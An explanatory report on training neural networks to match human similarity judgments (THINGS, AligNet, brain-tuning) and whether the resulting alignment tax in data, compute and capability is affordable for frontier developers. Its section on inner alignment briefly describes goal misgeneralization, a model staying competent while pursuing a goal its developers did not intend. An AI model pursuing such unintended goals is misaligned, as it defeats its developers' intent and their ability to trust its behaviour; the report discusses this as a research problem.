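# Training AI Models to Represent the World as Humans Do: Is It an Affordable Alignment Tax at Frontier Scale?

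## What the method is and what counts as its cost

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers, called a representation, before it produces an answer. Inputs with similar representations count as similar inside the network, but these similarities often differ from the ones people report. A human-representational regularizer is an extra term in the training objective that penalizes the network for this difference. Developers collect people's judgments about which items are alike, compare them with the network's similarities, and adjust the network so that the two agree more closely.

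Most experiments with the method have used image models. Some researchers hope that it makes a network generalize, and perhaps form goals, in more human ways. That would interest companies that build the largest general-purpose models, but they would have to weigh the possible benefit against what AI safety researchers call the alignment tax, the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one.

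### Representations and the odd-one-out task

A representation is a vector whose entries are the activations of the network's internal units. Researchers usually measure how similar two inputs are by taking the dot product of their vectors (multiplying the matching entries and adding the results) or the cosine, which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one.

Ordinary training does not determine much of this geometry. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that learns to sort pictures into a thousand classes. It has to keep the classes apart, but nothing in its objective places tabby cats closer to other cats than to raccoons. One standard image classifier placed lizards near plants and fruits because of shared texture, color or background (Muttenthaler, Greff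 and colleagues, 2024, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*). Models of this kind handle fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, fairly well, but do much worse on broad relations, such as the fact that a dog and a fish are both animals. Building a bigger model does not seem to help. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared many vision networks and found that size and architecture had essentially no effect on agreement with people, while the training data and the objective mattered a good deal.

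Nobody can read a person's activations, so researchers have to infer human representations from behavior, usually with the triplet odd-one-out task. For *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk saw three photographs without captions and picked the object least like the other two, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair. The third object provides context for the comparison. Tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. If people keep pairing two objects across many triplets, whatever the third object is, those two must be close in the human representation. The task also avoids numerical similarity ratings, because different people would interpret the scale differently.

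The largest collection of such answers, the THINGS dataset, contains 4.7 million judgments about 1,854 kinds of object. Researchers still use it as a reference, as in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026).

People do not always agree on which of three objects is the odd one out. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, nearly everyone picks the candelabra, but opinions divide over a knife, a table and a candelabra. For THINGS, psychologists collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and estimated from the disagreement that no predictor could match individual answers more than about 67% of the time, a limit called the noise ceiling. Guessing gets 33%, so a model that scores 60% has made most of the possible improvement over chance.

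### From one triplet to a training penalty

Suppose a very small network represents each picture with two numbers: dog as (1, 1), fish as (1, 0) and bicycle as (0, 2). The dot products are 1 for dog and fish, 2 for dog and bicycle, and 0 for fish and bicycle. By this measure, the dog is more similar to the bicycle than to the fish, perhaps because dogs and bicycles both appear in photographs of streets.

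To compare that with human choices, researchers convert the three dot products into probabilities with a function called the softmax. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which *s* stands for the dot product of a pair:

P(dog and fish are the closest pair) = exp(*s*<sub>dog,fish</sub>) / [exp(*s*<sub>dog,fish</sub>) + exp(*s*<sub>dog,bicycle</sub>) + exp(*s*<sub>fish,bicycle</sub>)]

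With the numbers above, this is 2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39 + 1), or about 24%. If training then moves fish to (2, 0) and bicycle to (0, 1) but leaves dog where it was, the dot products for the first two pairs swap, and so do their probabilities.

| Closest pair (odd one out) | Dot product before | Probability before | Dot product after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and fish (bicycle) | 1 | 24% | 2 | 67% |
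| Dog and bicycle (fish) | 2 | 67% | 1 | 24% |
| Fish and bicycle (dog) | 0 | 9% | 0 | 9% |

If a person chose the bicycle as the odd one out, the penalty for this triplet is the negative logarithm of the probability in the first row. It falls from 1.41 to 0.41. Averaged over many triplets, it gives a single number for the mismatch between network and people. (Where people disagree, the target can be a set of probabilities instead of one answer, as in AligNet, the 2024 method for image models.)

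The regularizer adds this number to whatever the network was learning already:

total loss = task loss + λ × mismatch with human similarities

Training lowers the total loss, and λ sets the exchange rate between its two parts. Suppose the move in the table also raises the task loss from 2.00 to 2.05, because the old arrangement helped with the task. At λ = 0.1 the total drops from 2.141 to 2.091, so training will tend toward the move. At λ = 0.01 the total rises from 2.014 to 2.054, so training will tend away from it. The break-even value is λ = 0.05, and at λ = 0 the human data have no influence.

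The 2023 and 2024 image studies use λ differently. They start from an already trained network, so they replace the task loss with a term that keeps the network close to its original state, and λ is the weight on that term. A larger λ in these studies therefore means less human influence.

### Why the method might bear on goals

As described so far, the method concerns which things a network groups together. The safety interest comes from a different problem, inner alignment, which means getting a trained model to pursue the goal that training rewarded rather than another goal that happened to fit the training data. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 for a narrower case, in which the trained system is itself an optimizer that searches for ways to reach an objective. They distinguished it from outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right objective to train on.

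Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a model stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. The usual example is human evolution, which appears in LessWrong's *Inner Alignment*, a reference page on a forum for alignment research. Natural selection favored ancestors who reproduced, and a desire for sex served that end well as long as sex led to children. During that time, no observer could have told from behavior alone whether people wanted the pleasure or the children. Now that contraception exists, people are as capable as ever, but many use their capability to have the pleasure without the children.

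Training a model to match human similarity judgments might make it more likely to learn the goals humans intend. Any finite set of training examples fits many goals, and which one a network learns depends partly on which is easiest to express in the concepts it already has. Suppose a model learns from examples of dogs and cats to keep animals from harm. If its representations group lizards with plants, the rule it learns may not cover lizards. If they group lizards with other animals, the intended rule is the natural one to learn. This is an extrapolation, because the image studies measured similarity judgments and classification in networks that had no meaningful goals. A model could also have the human concept of an animal and be indifferent to animals.

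### The alignment tax

The idea of the tax began as a claim about time. In an essay that EA Forum's *alignment tax* dates to February 2017, now available as Alignment Forum's *aligning adds time*, the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every corner, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky argued that the careful project would normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. He relied mostly on analogies with other engineering, such as NASA software written almost without bugs at a hundred times the usual cost per line, so the 50% is a judgment rather than a measurement on AI systems.

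Wiktionary traces the phrase *alignment tax* to a later talk, given in San Francisco in August 2019 by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who credited the notion to Yudkowsky. Christiano widened it from covering only time to covering any tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is competent. He described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment."

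The term "alignment tax" now covers developer time, extra computing and lost performance, according to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*. If there is no tax, no one has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. If alignment destroys all performance, the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Christiano saw two ways to respond to a tax between these extremes. Companies and governments can accept it, or researchers can reduce it, either by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. A human-representational regularizer takes the last approach, since it keeps the standard network and changes its training.

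For a developer's accounts the single word "cost" is too coarse. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, split it into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model: researchers' time, computing, payment for human feedback.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one.

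Leike roughly estimated the last two from OpenAI's experience. He guessed that turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that expense did not depend on the model's size. The process took about nine months the first time and could later be done in about three, because the team reused data and code.

Leike also proposed a way to express the performance tax in money. If the aligned model needs T% more computing to answer as well as the baseline, the tax is T%. A model that must always generate two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. In his other example, a model needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, which he counts as a 40% tax. The tax is 30% if we count only the extra answers, as he did in the first example. This small slip shows how easily two teams could report different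 taxes for the same model.

Most papers use a simpler measure. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's score on a general evaluation after safety training. A single score like this can hide large losses on particular tasks. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a model of about four billion parameters on preferences between answers. The model lost half a point at extracting facts from financial filings and 30 points on a routing task. Neither paper tested human similarity judgments, but with those too, a developer has to check each of the abilities its customers pay for.

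*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had already drawn similar distinctions for competition between AI systems. It calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build or run, and date-competitive if it arrives no later, or not much later. Kokotajlo compares a system with its rivals, whereas Leike compares a model with its own unaligned version, and a developer needs both comparisons. Which kind of competitiveness matters most depends on how AI develops. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first system past some threshold improves itself very rapidly, so a project loses if its system is 100 days late, even if that system is twice as capable at half the price. The date hardly matters in another scenario, where AI spreads through the economy over decades.

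### When the tax is negative

Under these definitions, the performance tax is negative if the aligned model outperforms the baseline. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) refers to "taxes/bonuses", although it reports a small tax. One method can produce a tax on one task and a bonus on another. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), increasing the strength of alignment in a seven-billion-parameter model lowered its score on school mathematics from 82 to 66 and raised its score on a test of truthfulness from 56 to 61.

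The usual example of a bonus is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. *The case for a negative alignment tax* cites Anthropic's 2022 finding that RLHF improved the performance of its large models but reduced that of models below about ten billion parameters. One commenter on the post pointed out that RLHF rewards helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the gain may come from training for helpfulness, while training for harmlessness alone would still reduce performance. Another argued that the method should be compared with the best other use of the money. If a lab knows a cheaper way to get the same improvement, what it spends on the safety method is still a tax. This objection matters for similarity training because its advocates rely on gains in ordinary performance.

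Those gains are real in image models, but they depend on how the human signal is added. In the 2023 study, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted two transformations of a network's representations to the same human answers. The naive one was optimized almost only for agreement with people. It disrupted the fine structure of the representations, so an image kept its nearest neighbor in only 12% of cases, and performance on later tasks fell. The other transformation included a term to preserve that structure. It kept the nearest neighbor in 76% of cases, agreed with people nearly as well, and improved both few-shot learning and anomaly detection.

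A developer deciding whether to adopt the method at frontier scale would therefore have to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. What does enough human similarity data cost, and can a model generate most of it?
2. How much computing, engineering and delay does the extra training step add?
3. Which capabilities rise or fall, and by how much?
4. Do results from image models hold for frontier language models?
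5. Does the method make unintended goals less likely?
6. Would a company pay for it if its competitors did not?
7. How large would the safety benefit have to be to justify the cost, and which tests could show it?

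## Getting the human data: collecting it or synthesizing it

Human similarity judgments are cheap to collect for pictures of everyday objects. The THINGS dataset has one photograph for each kind of object, and 12,340 people gave its 4.7 million answers, about 380 each. Muttenthaler and colleagues published what they paid for the answers in Levels, a smaller and newer dataset they collected to test their AligNet models.

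### What one judgment costs

The AligNet team recruited 508 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and kept the answers of 473. Most of the other 35 had failed easy check questions or let too many triplets time out. A session had 330 triplets, lasted about 45 minutes and paid £7.70 plus a £0.77 bonus. That is 2.6 pence per answer, or 2.8 pence per usable answer if the other 35 also received full pay.

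At those rates, a dataset the size of THINGS would cost roughly £120,000 to £130,000 in participant pay and take participants about 10,700 hours. This estimate leaves out platform fees and the salaries of the researchers who design and check the task. The THINGS data came from a different marketplace, where pay may have differed.

Companies rarely publish the cost of a frontier training run, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. The largest runs have grown much larger since then. The £130,000 (about $170,000) is less than 0.2% of even that 2023 figure, and would still be under 2% if fees, staff and a failed first attempt multiplied the bill by ten.

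Levels is for testing models, and five people answered each of its image triplets. A participant's answer matched the majority of the others 62% of the time when the three images came from broadly different categories, 66% when all three came from the same category, and 89% when two came from one category and one from another. So people disagree most about the broad relations that image models also get wrong.

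Other formats yield more data per session. In the ImageNet-HSJ dataset, people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) turned each screen into six triplets. All six depend on the same two choices, so the real saving is less than sixfold.

### More triplets than anyone can ask about

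The number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the number of images. For THINGS it is 1,854 × 1,853 × 1,852 / 6, or about 1.06 billion, and the 4.7 million answers cover less than half a percent of them. At 2.6 pence per answer, one answer to every triplet would cost about £27 million, which a large company could pay. ImageNet, a standard public collection, has 1.28 million training photographs and therefore about 3.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> triplets, which at the same price would cost around a hundred times the world's annual economic output.

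Half a percent of the possible triplets is enough for THINGS because the answers overlap. Each answer compares three pairs of objects, so every possible pair comes up about eight times on average, and every photograph appears in about 7,600 triplets. Researchers can use these answers to place all 1,854 objects relative to each other, but they have no direct evidence about any photograph outside the set.

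To fill this gap, Muttenthaler and colleagues built a surrogate teacher for AligNet. They adjusted an existing vision model's representations to fit the THINGS answers, then used the model to label triplets of ImageNet photographs. The adjustment raised the model's agreement with people on THINGS from 44% to 62%, close to the noise ceiling of 67%. The team generated 10 million synthetic triplets, about one in 35 billion of those possible, and found that generating more did not improve performance on later tasks.

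The teacher saves less money than the huge number of possible triplets suggests. If 10 million answers are enough, a company could buy them from people for about £260,000 to £280,000. But each person gives only one choice, while the teacher gives a probability for each of the three options. Estimating those probabilities by asking 25 people about each triplet would cost more than £6 million. The teacher can also label new photographs on demand.

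However, synthetic answers contain no new evidence about people. All 10 million derive from the THINGS judgments and what the vision model had already learned. Results may have stopped improving beyond that number only because the students had learned what they could from this teacher. More human answers, or answers about a wider range of images, might still help.

### Brain recordings

Researchers can also use brain-tuning, which means recording people's brain activity while they look at pictures or listen to speech and training a network to predict the recordings. These data are far more expensive. *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues, 2025) combines eight public datasets of people looking at images and estimates the hourly price of recording from the published rates of recording services. The last column of the table shows the paper's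 hourly prices multiplied by its hours of recording.

| Method | What it measures | Cost per hour | Public image data | Implied recording cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Electrical activity at the scalp | $263 | 136 hours, 66 people | $36,000 |
| MEG | Magnetic fields from that activity | $550 | 46 hours, 4 people | $26,000 |
| fMRI, 3 tesla | Changes in blood oxygen | $935 | 155 hours, 10 people | $145,000 |
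| fMRI, 7 tesla | The same, with a stronger magnet | $1,093 | 160 hours, 4 people | $175,000 |

Participants in Levels earned about £11.30 ($15) an hour, and an hour in the cheaper fMRI scanner costs roughly 60 times as much. EEG is cheaper than fMRI but noisier. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a proposal to train large models on brain data, raises the possibility of predicting fMRI activity from EEG, which could eventually give nearly fMRI's precision at EEG's price.

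When Banville and colleagues trained models to identify images from the recordings, accuracy rose with the logarithm of recording time, so each doubling of the hours improved accuracy by roughly the same amount. Recording the same person for longer helped much more than recording more people.

Pooling data from several people worked better for speech. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) tuned small speech models on fMRI recordings from three people, who had each listened to about 16 hours of radio stories, and tested the models on other people. The pooled model needed only about a fifth of a new person's data to predict that person's brain activity as well as the untuned model did with all of it. A model tuned on one person needed about twice as much as the pooled model. The fivefold reduction applies to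 the data needed to predict a new person's brain activity. It does not mean that a developer could improve a speech model with a fifth of the recordings, and the gains from tuning kept growing as Moussa and Toneva added hours.

According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap, brain data would be worth collecting if it provided information that behavior cannot reveal, or if it delivered more bits per dollar than behavior does. The second condition is hard to meet. The roadmap cites estimates of 39 bits per second for speech and about 7 for the best decoding of text from fMRI. At the hourly prices above, a person talking supplies roughly 9,500 bits per dollar and a scanner about 27. An odd-one-out answer carries at most 1.6 bits, or just under 50 bits per dollar. By this crude measure, these answers are not much better value than fMRI, but all of their information concerns similarity,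 unlike most of what people say.

Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, derived a rule for when to buy brain recordings instead of more ordinary training labels. They used a simplified model in which brain activity and correct answers both depend linearly on the input. With a large budget, brain data is worth collecting only if *F* is above 1 (and δ is positive):

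*F* = (*c*<sub>T</sub> / *c*<sub>B</sub>) × ((*d*<sub>x</sub> − *d*<sub>ℓ</sub>) / *d*<sub>x</sub>) × (σ² / δ)

Here *c*<sub>T</sub> is the cost of one label and *c*<sub>B</sub> the cost of one brain response. The input has *d*<sub>x</sub> dimensions, and the recorded brain activity responds to only *d*<sub>ℓ</sub> of them. σ² is the noise in the labels, and δ measures how hard it is to learn from the recordings. In the paper's fMRI example, brain data was no longer worth buying once a response cost 20 times as much as a label. At the prices above, a response costs about 60 times as much as a label if people label one image every two seconds, as fast as the scanner records responses.

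Lewis and colleagues also found a limit to what brain data can be worth when labels are plentiful, however many hours a developer records:

maximum value in labels = σ² (*d*<sub>x</sub> − *d*<sub>ℓ</sub>)² / (*d*<sub>x</sub> *m*²)

The new term, *m*, measures how much of the task depends on features missing from the recorded activity. It is 0 if nothing is missing and 1 if everything is. The fMRI example has 4,096 input dimensions, 410 brain dimensions and *m* = 0.05, chosen to favor brain data. If the label noise σ² is 1, the limit is about 1.3 million labels, so a developer that already had 100 million would save about 1% of them. At *m* = 0.5, the limit drops to about 13,000 labels. Real networks are not linear, and the theory does not cover similarity judgments, but it implies that brain data is least valuable to the developers with the most training data, which are the frontier companies.

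### Text, plans and actions

Frontier companies train their models mostly on text, and increasingly on actions such as writing and running code. A dataset of photographed objects doesn't measure which plans people consider alike, and inner alignment is more about plans than objects.

People can compare three words almost as quickly as three pictures, but plans take longer. Reading three 150-word plans would take nearly two minutes, compared with about eight seconds for a picture triplet. At the pay rate in Levels, 4.7 million answers would cost about £1.8 million. If the task needed experts paid five times as much, the cost would be about £9 million, more than a tenth of the old figure for GPT-4. These numbers are extrapolations and hold only if plans need as many answers as objects did.

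It is also unclear which plans to include. Researchers can list objects by name, but no comparable list of plans exists. One existing dataset of human values covers 50 actions, which make only 19,600 triplets. At Levels prices, having 25 people answer each triplet would cost about £13,000, but 50 actions are a tiny part of what an AI agent can do.

Brain recordings have the same gap. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) surveyed 21 large brain-imaging datasets and found that most cover vision and language, which AI already handles well. Neuroscientists do study abilities such as social reasoning, but typically in small, short experiments. Mineault and colleagues propose collecting think-aloud data, in which people describe their steps as they work on a problem, together with eye-tracking and brain recordings. Their first milestone is about 500 hours, which would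 cost around $470,000 using the cheaper fMRI scanner. They chose that size because neuroscientists have widely reused datasets of similar length, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how much data a model would need.

Games could supply plans and actions together. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests recording people while they play games such as Diplomacy, in which players negotiate, cooperate and guess each other's intentions. The paper reports no known attempt to tune a model on brain recordings from games. It does mention an experiment closely related to human values, in which researchers tuned language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions. They found no effect, perhaps because they had too little data.

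### Language models as judges

A developer might ask a language model, instead of human participants, which plans are alike. The best evidence for this approach is *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025), in which several models rated the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers turned each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional map with similar rocks close together, and did the same with human ratings. They then used each map to predict how people in a separate experiment had sorted 120 rocks into ten geological categories.

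The maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout predicted people's choices better than the map from human ratings did. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so the human map was noisy, and the models may have averaged out the noise. The models still differed from people in places. For example, GPT-4o's map correlated only weakly (0.32) with human ratings on the red-to-green dimension.

Models of this kind did less well on Levels. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with people about as often as the better ordinary vision models and much less often than models trained with AligNet. Newer models may have closed the gap, but a developer who had used either Gemini model as the teacher would have passed on to the student model the mistakes that the human data corrected.

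Synthetic judgments can make evaluation circular. If a language model supplies the judgments and the developer trains a similar model on them, the two will agree even where both differ from people. A high score against the synthetic judgments would therefore not measure human alignment. Developers can avoid this by reserving a set of human answers for testing. Levels serves this purpose for AligNet, and its participants earned at most £4,300 in total. A similar test set for plans would cost more per answer but could be far smaller than a training set.

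### Which context, and whose judgments

People's similarity judgments depend on context, so even a perfect record of their answers would not give one fixed similarity for each pair. Born and colleagues give the example of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. A model that ignores context groups the cart with the canoe, since both are vehicles, and picks the dog as the odd one out. When the three appear with a picture of a deer, people think of animals and pick the canoe.

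To capture this, Born and colleagues changed how the model computes similarity. An ordinary dot product weights every feature equally, but theirs computes new weights from the context image, so a picture of a deer increases the weight of animal-related features. This improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% over a model that ignored context. AligNet models improved too, so tuning on human judgments had not solved the problem.

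*Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment* (Daggett, Del Sordo et al., 2026) varied the context in which people rated medical images and household items, then trained vision models on the ratings. The models' performance differed widely with the context, and the researchers warn that similarity data may be an "unstable foundation" for AI. The problem could be worse for plans. Two ways of raising money may look alike to an accountant but very different to someone asking whether they are honest. A developer would have to decide which question to ask raters, and each additional question would require a new set of ratings.

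The choice of participants also matters because, as Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge, representations may vary systematically between individuals and cultures. Everyone in Levels was between 18 and 50 and fluent in English, with an average age of about 32. Collecting a set the size of THINGS from each of five populations would cost about £650,000 in pay. A frontier company could easily afford that, but it would still have to decide what to do when the populations disagree. If 60% of people choose one answer and 40% another, the usual training target is a 60/40 split. That target is the same whether everyone is unsure or two groups hold firm and opposite views, and in the second case the model learns a compromise that neither group holds.

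Training can also copy human mistakes. If most people grouped a whale with a shark rather than with a cow, the penalty would push the model toward the same grouping, even if it had already learned from text that whales are mammals. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that human judgment is often flawed and contradictory, and that perfect agreement with it may not always be desirable.

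## Adding the human signal to training: steps, compute and complexity

The training step needs little compute by frontier standards. Finding settings that work and repeating evaluations afterward would probably use more of a developer's resources. The most detailed public example is the version of AligNet that Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025.

### How AligNet works

THINGS records only single choices, so the team estimated how sure people were by fitting a statistical model called VICE to all the answers. VICE gives each object a position in a space of learned features and a range of uncertainty around it. The team drew 50 sets of positions from these ranges and averaged the choices they implied to get a probability for each of the three pairs in a triplet, such as 70%, 20% and 10%.

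These probabilities are the training target for the teacher. The team started from SigLIP-So400m, a model with about 400 million parameters that learned from captioned images. It turns each picture into a vector *x* of 1,152 numbers. The team froze the model and trained only an affine map on top of it, which multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant:

*x*′ = *Wx* + *b*

*W* and *b* contain about 1.3 million numbers, or 0.3% as many as the model. Training chooses them to minimize this loss:

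teacher loss = average over triplets of Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*) + λ‖*W* − *wI*‖²

The sum covers the three pairs in a triplet, *p* is the human probability from VICE, and *q* is the probability implied by the mapped vectors. This sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. In the other term, *I* is the identity matrix and *w* is the average of *W*'s diagonal entries. The term penalizes *W* for doing anything except scaling all vectors by the same factor. Uniform scaling leaves every image's nearest neighbors unchanged, so the penalty protects the fine distinctions that SigLIP already makes. This map alone raised the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS from 44% to 62%.

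The team then ran the ImageNet photographs through the teacher and used the resulting vectors to sort them into 500 clusters of similar images. Each AligNet triplet has two photographs from one cluster and one from another. The teacher labels each triplet with softmax probabilities. It has to process each photograph only once, because the stored vectors can be reused to label any number of triplets.

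Finally, the team trained other image models, the students, on these labels:

student loss = average over triplets of Σ *p*′ log(*p*′ / *q*′) + λ‖θ − θ<sub>0</sub>‖²

Here *p*′ is the teacher's probability, *q*′ is the student's, θ is the student's current weights and θ<sub>0</sub> is its weights before fine-tuning. The KL term transfers the human-like similarities. The other term penalizes changes to the student's pretrained weights, which protects the skills it learned in pretraining. This safeguard is less direct than the teacher's, since small changes to many weights can still rearrange the representations.

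The student's softmax needs one more setting, called the temperature. Suppose a student's three dot products are 300, 280 and 250. The softmax would give the first pair almost 100%, however unsure people were. The team therefore divided the student's dot products by a temperature of 100, which they found by trying several values. In this example, the probabilities become 41%, 34% and 25%, so the student's output can reflect different degrees of uncertainty.

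### Two shortcuts that fail

Muttenthaler and colleagues tried skipping the teacher and fine-tuning two image models directly on the human answers, with a range of settings. In almost every case, the model got worse at one-shot classification on ImageNet, where it gets a single labeled example of each class. It also agreed with people less than an AligNet model did, even on THINGS.

Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, attribute this to the small number of photographs in THINGS. They write that large vision models immediately overfit to so few images and forget many of their earlier skills. The number of images may be only part of the explanation. When the AligNet team cut its own image set by a factor of 100, to about 13,000 photographs, most of the gain in one-shot accuracy remained. That is still seven times as many as THINGS has, but THINGS also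 uses randomly chosen triplets and single choices, whereas AligNet uses clustered triplets and probabilities. The comparison between the two datasets changed all of these at once, so it does not show which one caused the damage.

Random triplets seem to be part of the problem. Students trained on random ImageNet triplets did consistently and substantially worse at one-shot classification than students trained on clustered triplets, even though the same teacher labeled both sets. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so three random photographs come from three different classes about 99.7% of the time. A student trained on random triplets would rarely learn which images belong close together.

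Triplets built from ImageNet's class labels worked as well as those built from clusters. Text passages and plans usually have no such labels, so a language-model developer would probably need clusters. But the clusters come from the teacher, so a poor teacher would produce uninformative triplets and also label them wrongly.

### Where the human signal can enter

AligNet fine-tunes pretrained models. A developer could instead fit only a linear map, like the teacher's, or include the human term throughout pretraining. The pretraining row in this table is an extrapolation, because Muttenthaler and colleagues did not combine AligNet with another pretraining objective.

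| Point of entry | Extra models | Tuning runs | Evaluations to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map after training | VICE | Cheap, since each run trains only the map | Tests of tools that use the mapped vectors |
| Fine-tuning | VICE, the teacher and a copy of the starting weights | A search over learning rate, λ and temperature | All capability and safety tests on the finished model |
| Term throughout pretraining | VICE and a teacher that can label pretraining data | Small pretraining runs at several settings, then the full run | Tests during the run and on the finished model |

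The linear map takes by far the least compute. The model processes the 1,854 THINGS photographs once, and all further training uses the stored vectors. The 2025 version is also simpler than the gLocal transformation of 2023, which needed an extra set of images to check that nearest neighbors stayed in place.

For some models, the map produces nearly as much agreement with people as fine-tuning does. A base-size SigLIP model reached 61.5% on THINGS with the map alone and 62.5% with AligNet. But a large classifier trained only on ImageNet reached 44% with the map and 61% with AligNet, perhaps because a linear map can only reweight and recombine features the model already has. The map also lowered agreement on the fine-grained triplets in Levels for five of seven models, while AligNet lowered it for none.

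A map on top of a frozen language model would not change what the model writes, because the model would still choose each word from its original vectors. The map might improve a search tool that compares the mapped vectors, but it could not affect the model's goals. A developer interested in inner alignment would have to change the network itself.

Fine-tuning does that, though unevenly. The AligNet loss applies only to the final representation, and the reorganization was weaker in the earlier layers of the one student model whose layers the team compared. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) applies a similar method, ReSO, to language models and human moral judgments, computing the similarity loss at the model's internal layers.

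ReSO also protects existing skills differently from AligNet, which penalizes changes to the weights. ReSO instead adds ordinary text to the training, and a KL term penalizes the model when its next-word probabilities on that text differ from those of a frozen copy of the original. This protects the model's behavior more directly, but the frozen copy has to process all of that text too. For a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, the copy alone would need two terabytes of memory.

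A developer also has to decide when to fine-tune. Frontier language models go through several stages of training after pretraining, usually including reinforcement learning, which rewards them for successful answers and actions. If human-like concepts influence which goals a model forms, they should probably be in place before reinforcement learning. But later training could undo some of the change, so the developer would have to measure the model's agreement with humans again at the end, or keep the human term in the loss throughout. The AligNet experiments tested the student models directly after fine-tuning, so they do not show how later training would affect the change.

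### The cost of finding good settings

A successful training run can be very short. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) fine-tuned four models that process both images and text on 22,157 similarity triplets, using machines with eight GPUs. At the batch sizes it reports, one pass through the data takes about 170 to 690 steps.

Before those runs, however, the researchers did a separate automated search for settings for each model family. The best learning rates differed by a factor of about three and the best temperatures by a factor of 20. The searches also chose settings by how well the resulting models agreed with people. A frontier developer would have to test general abilities as well, because a setting that maximizes agreement can damage those abilities, as the naive transformation did in 2023.

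AligNet gives some reason to expect less tuning. The team used a temperature of 100 for all its fine-tuned students, and the settings it had chosen for SigLIP also worked for CLIP, an older model of the same general kind. But these were image models with the same basic architecture, and most were the same size. To train a model from scratch on AligNet, the team had to search again, and it chose a temperature of 1,000.

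Tuning is much harder when the human term is part of pretraining, since each new setting requires another pretraining run. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) added a concept term to the training of language models and averaged its results over three runs with different random seeds. A frontier company could not afford three runs at full size, so it would have to choose λ on small models and hope that the choice still worked on the large one.

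### Is the computing cost really minimal?

Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), a press release about AligNet, says that the gains come at "minimal computational cost" and that fine-tuning takes several orders of magnitude less computing than retraining from scratch. Muttenthaler and colleagues report neither the number of fine-tuning steps nor the hardware, so readers can only check these claims against a range of assumptions.

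In one pass through 10 million triplets, the student processes 30 million images, with each ImageNet photograph appearing about 23 times. For comparison, CLIP processed about 12.8 billion images in pretraining (400 million captioned images, 32 times each). An image classifier of the type AligNet used might process ImageNet 300 times, or 384 million images in total.

The from-scratch experiment gives a plausible upper bound. It ran for a million steps with a batch size of 1,024. If the batch size counts triplets, as it does in the paper's loss formula, the model went through the dataset about 100 times.

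| Length of AligNet training | Images processed | Compared with ImageNet pretraining | Compared with CLIP pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 30 million | 8% | 0.2% |
| Ten passes | 300 million | 78% | 2.3% |
| A million steps | 3.1 billion | 800% | 24% |

For a model like CLIP, one pass takes about 430 times less computing than pretraining, which roughly fits the press release. For the ImageNet classifiers, one pass takes only 13 times less, and ten passes would take nearly as much computing as training the model again. The claim that fine-tuning takes several orders of magnitude less computing is therefore plausible only for student models with very large pretraining runs, and only if fine-tuning was short. These figures also leave out the computing used to search for settings.

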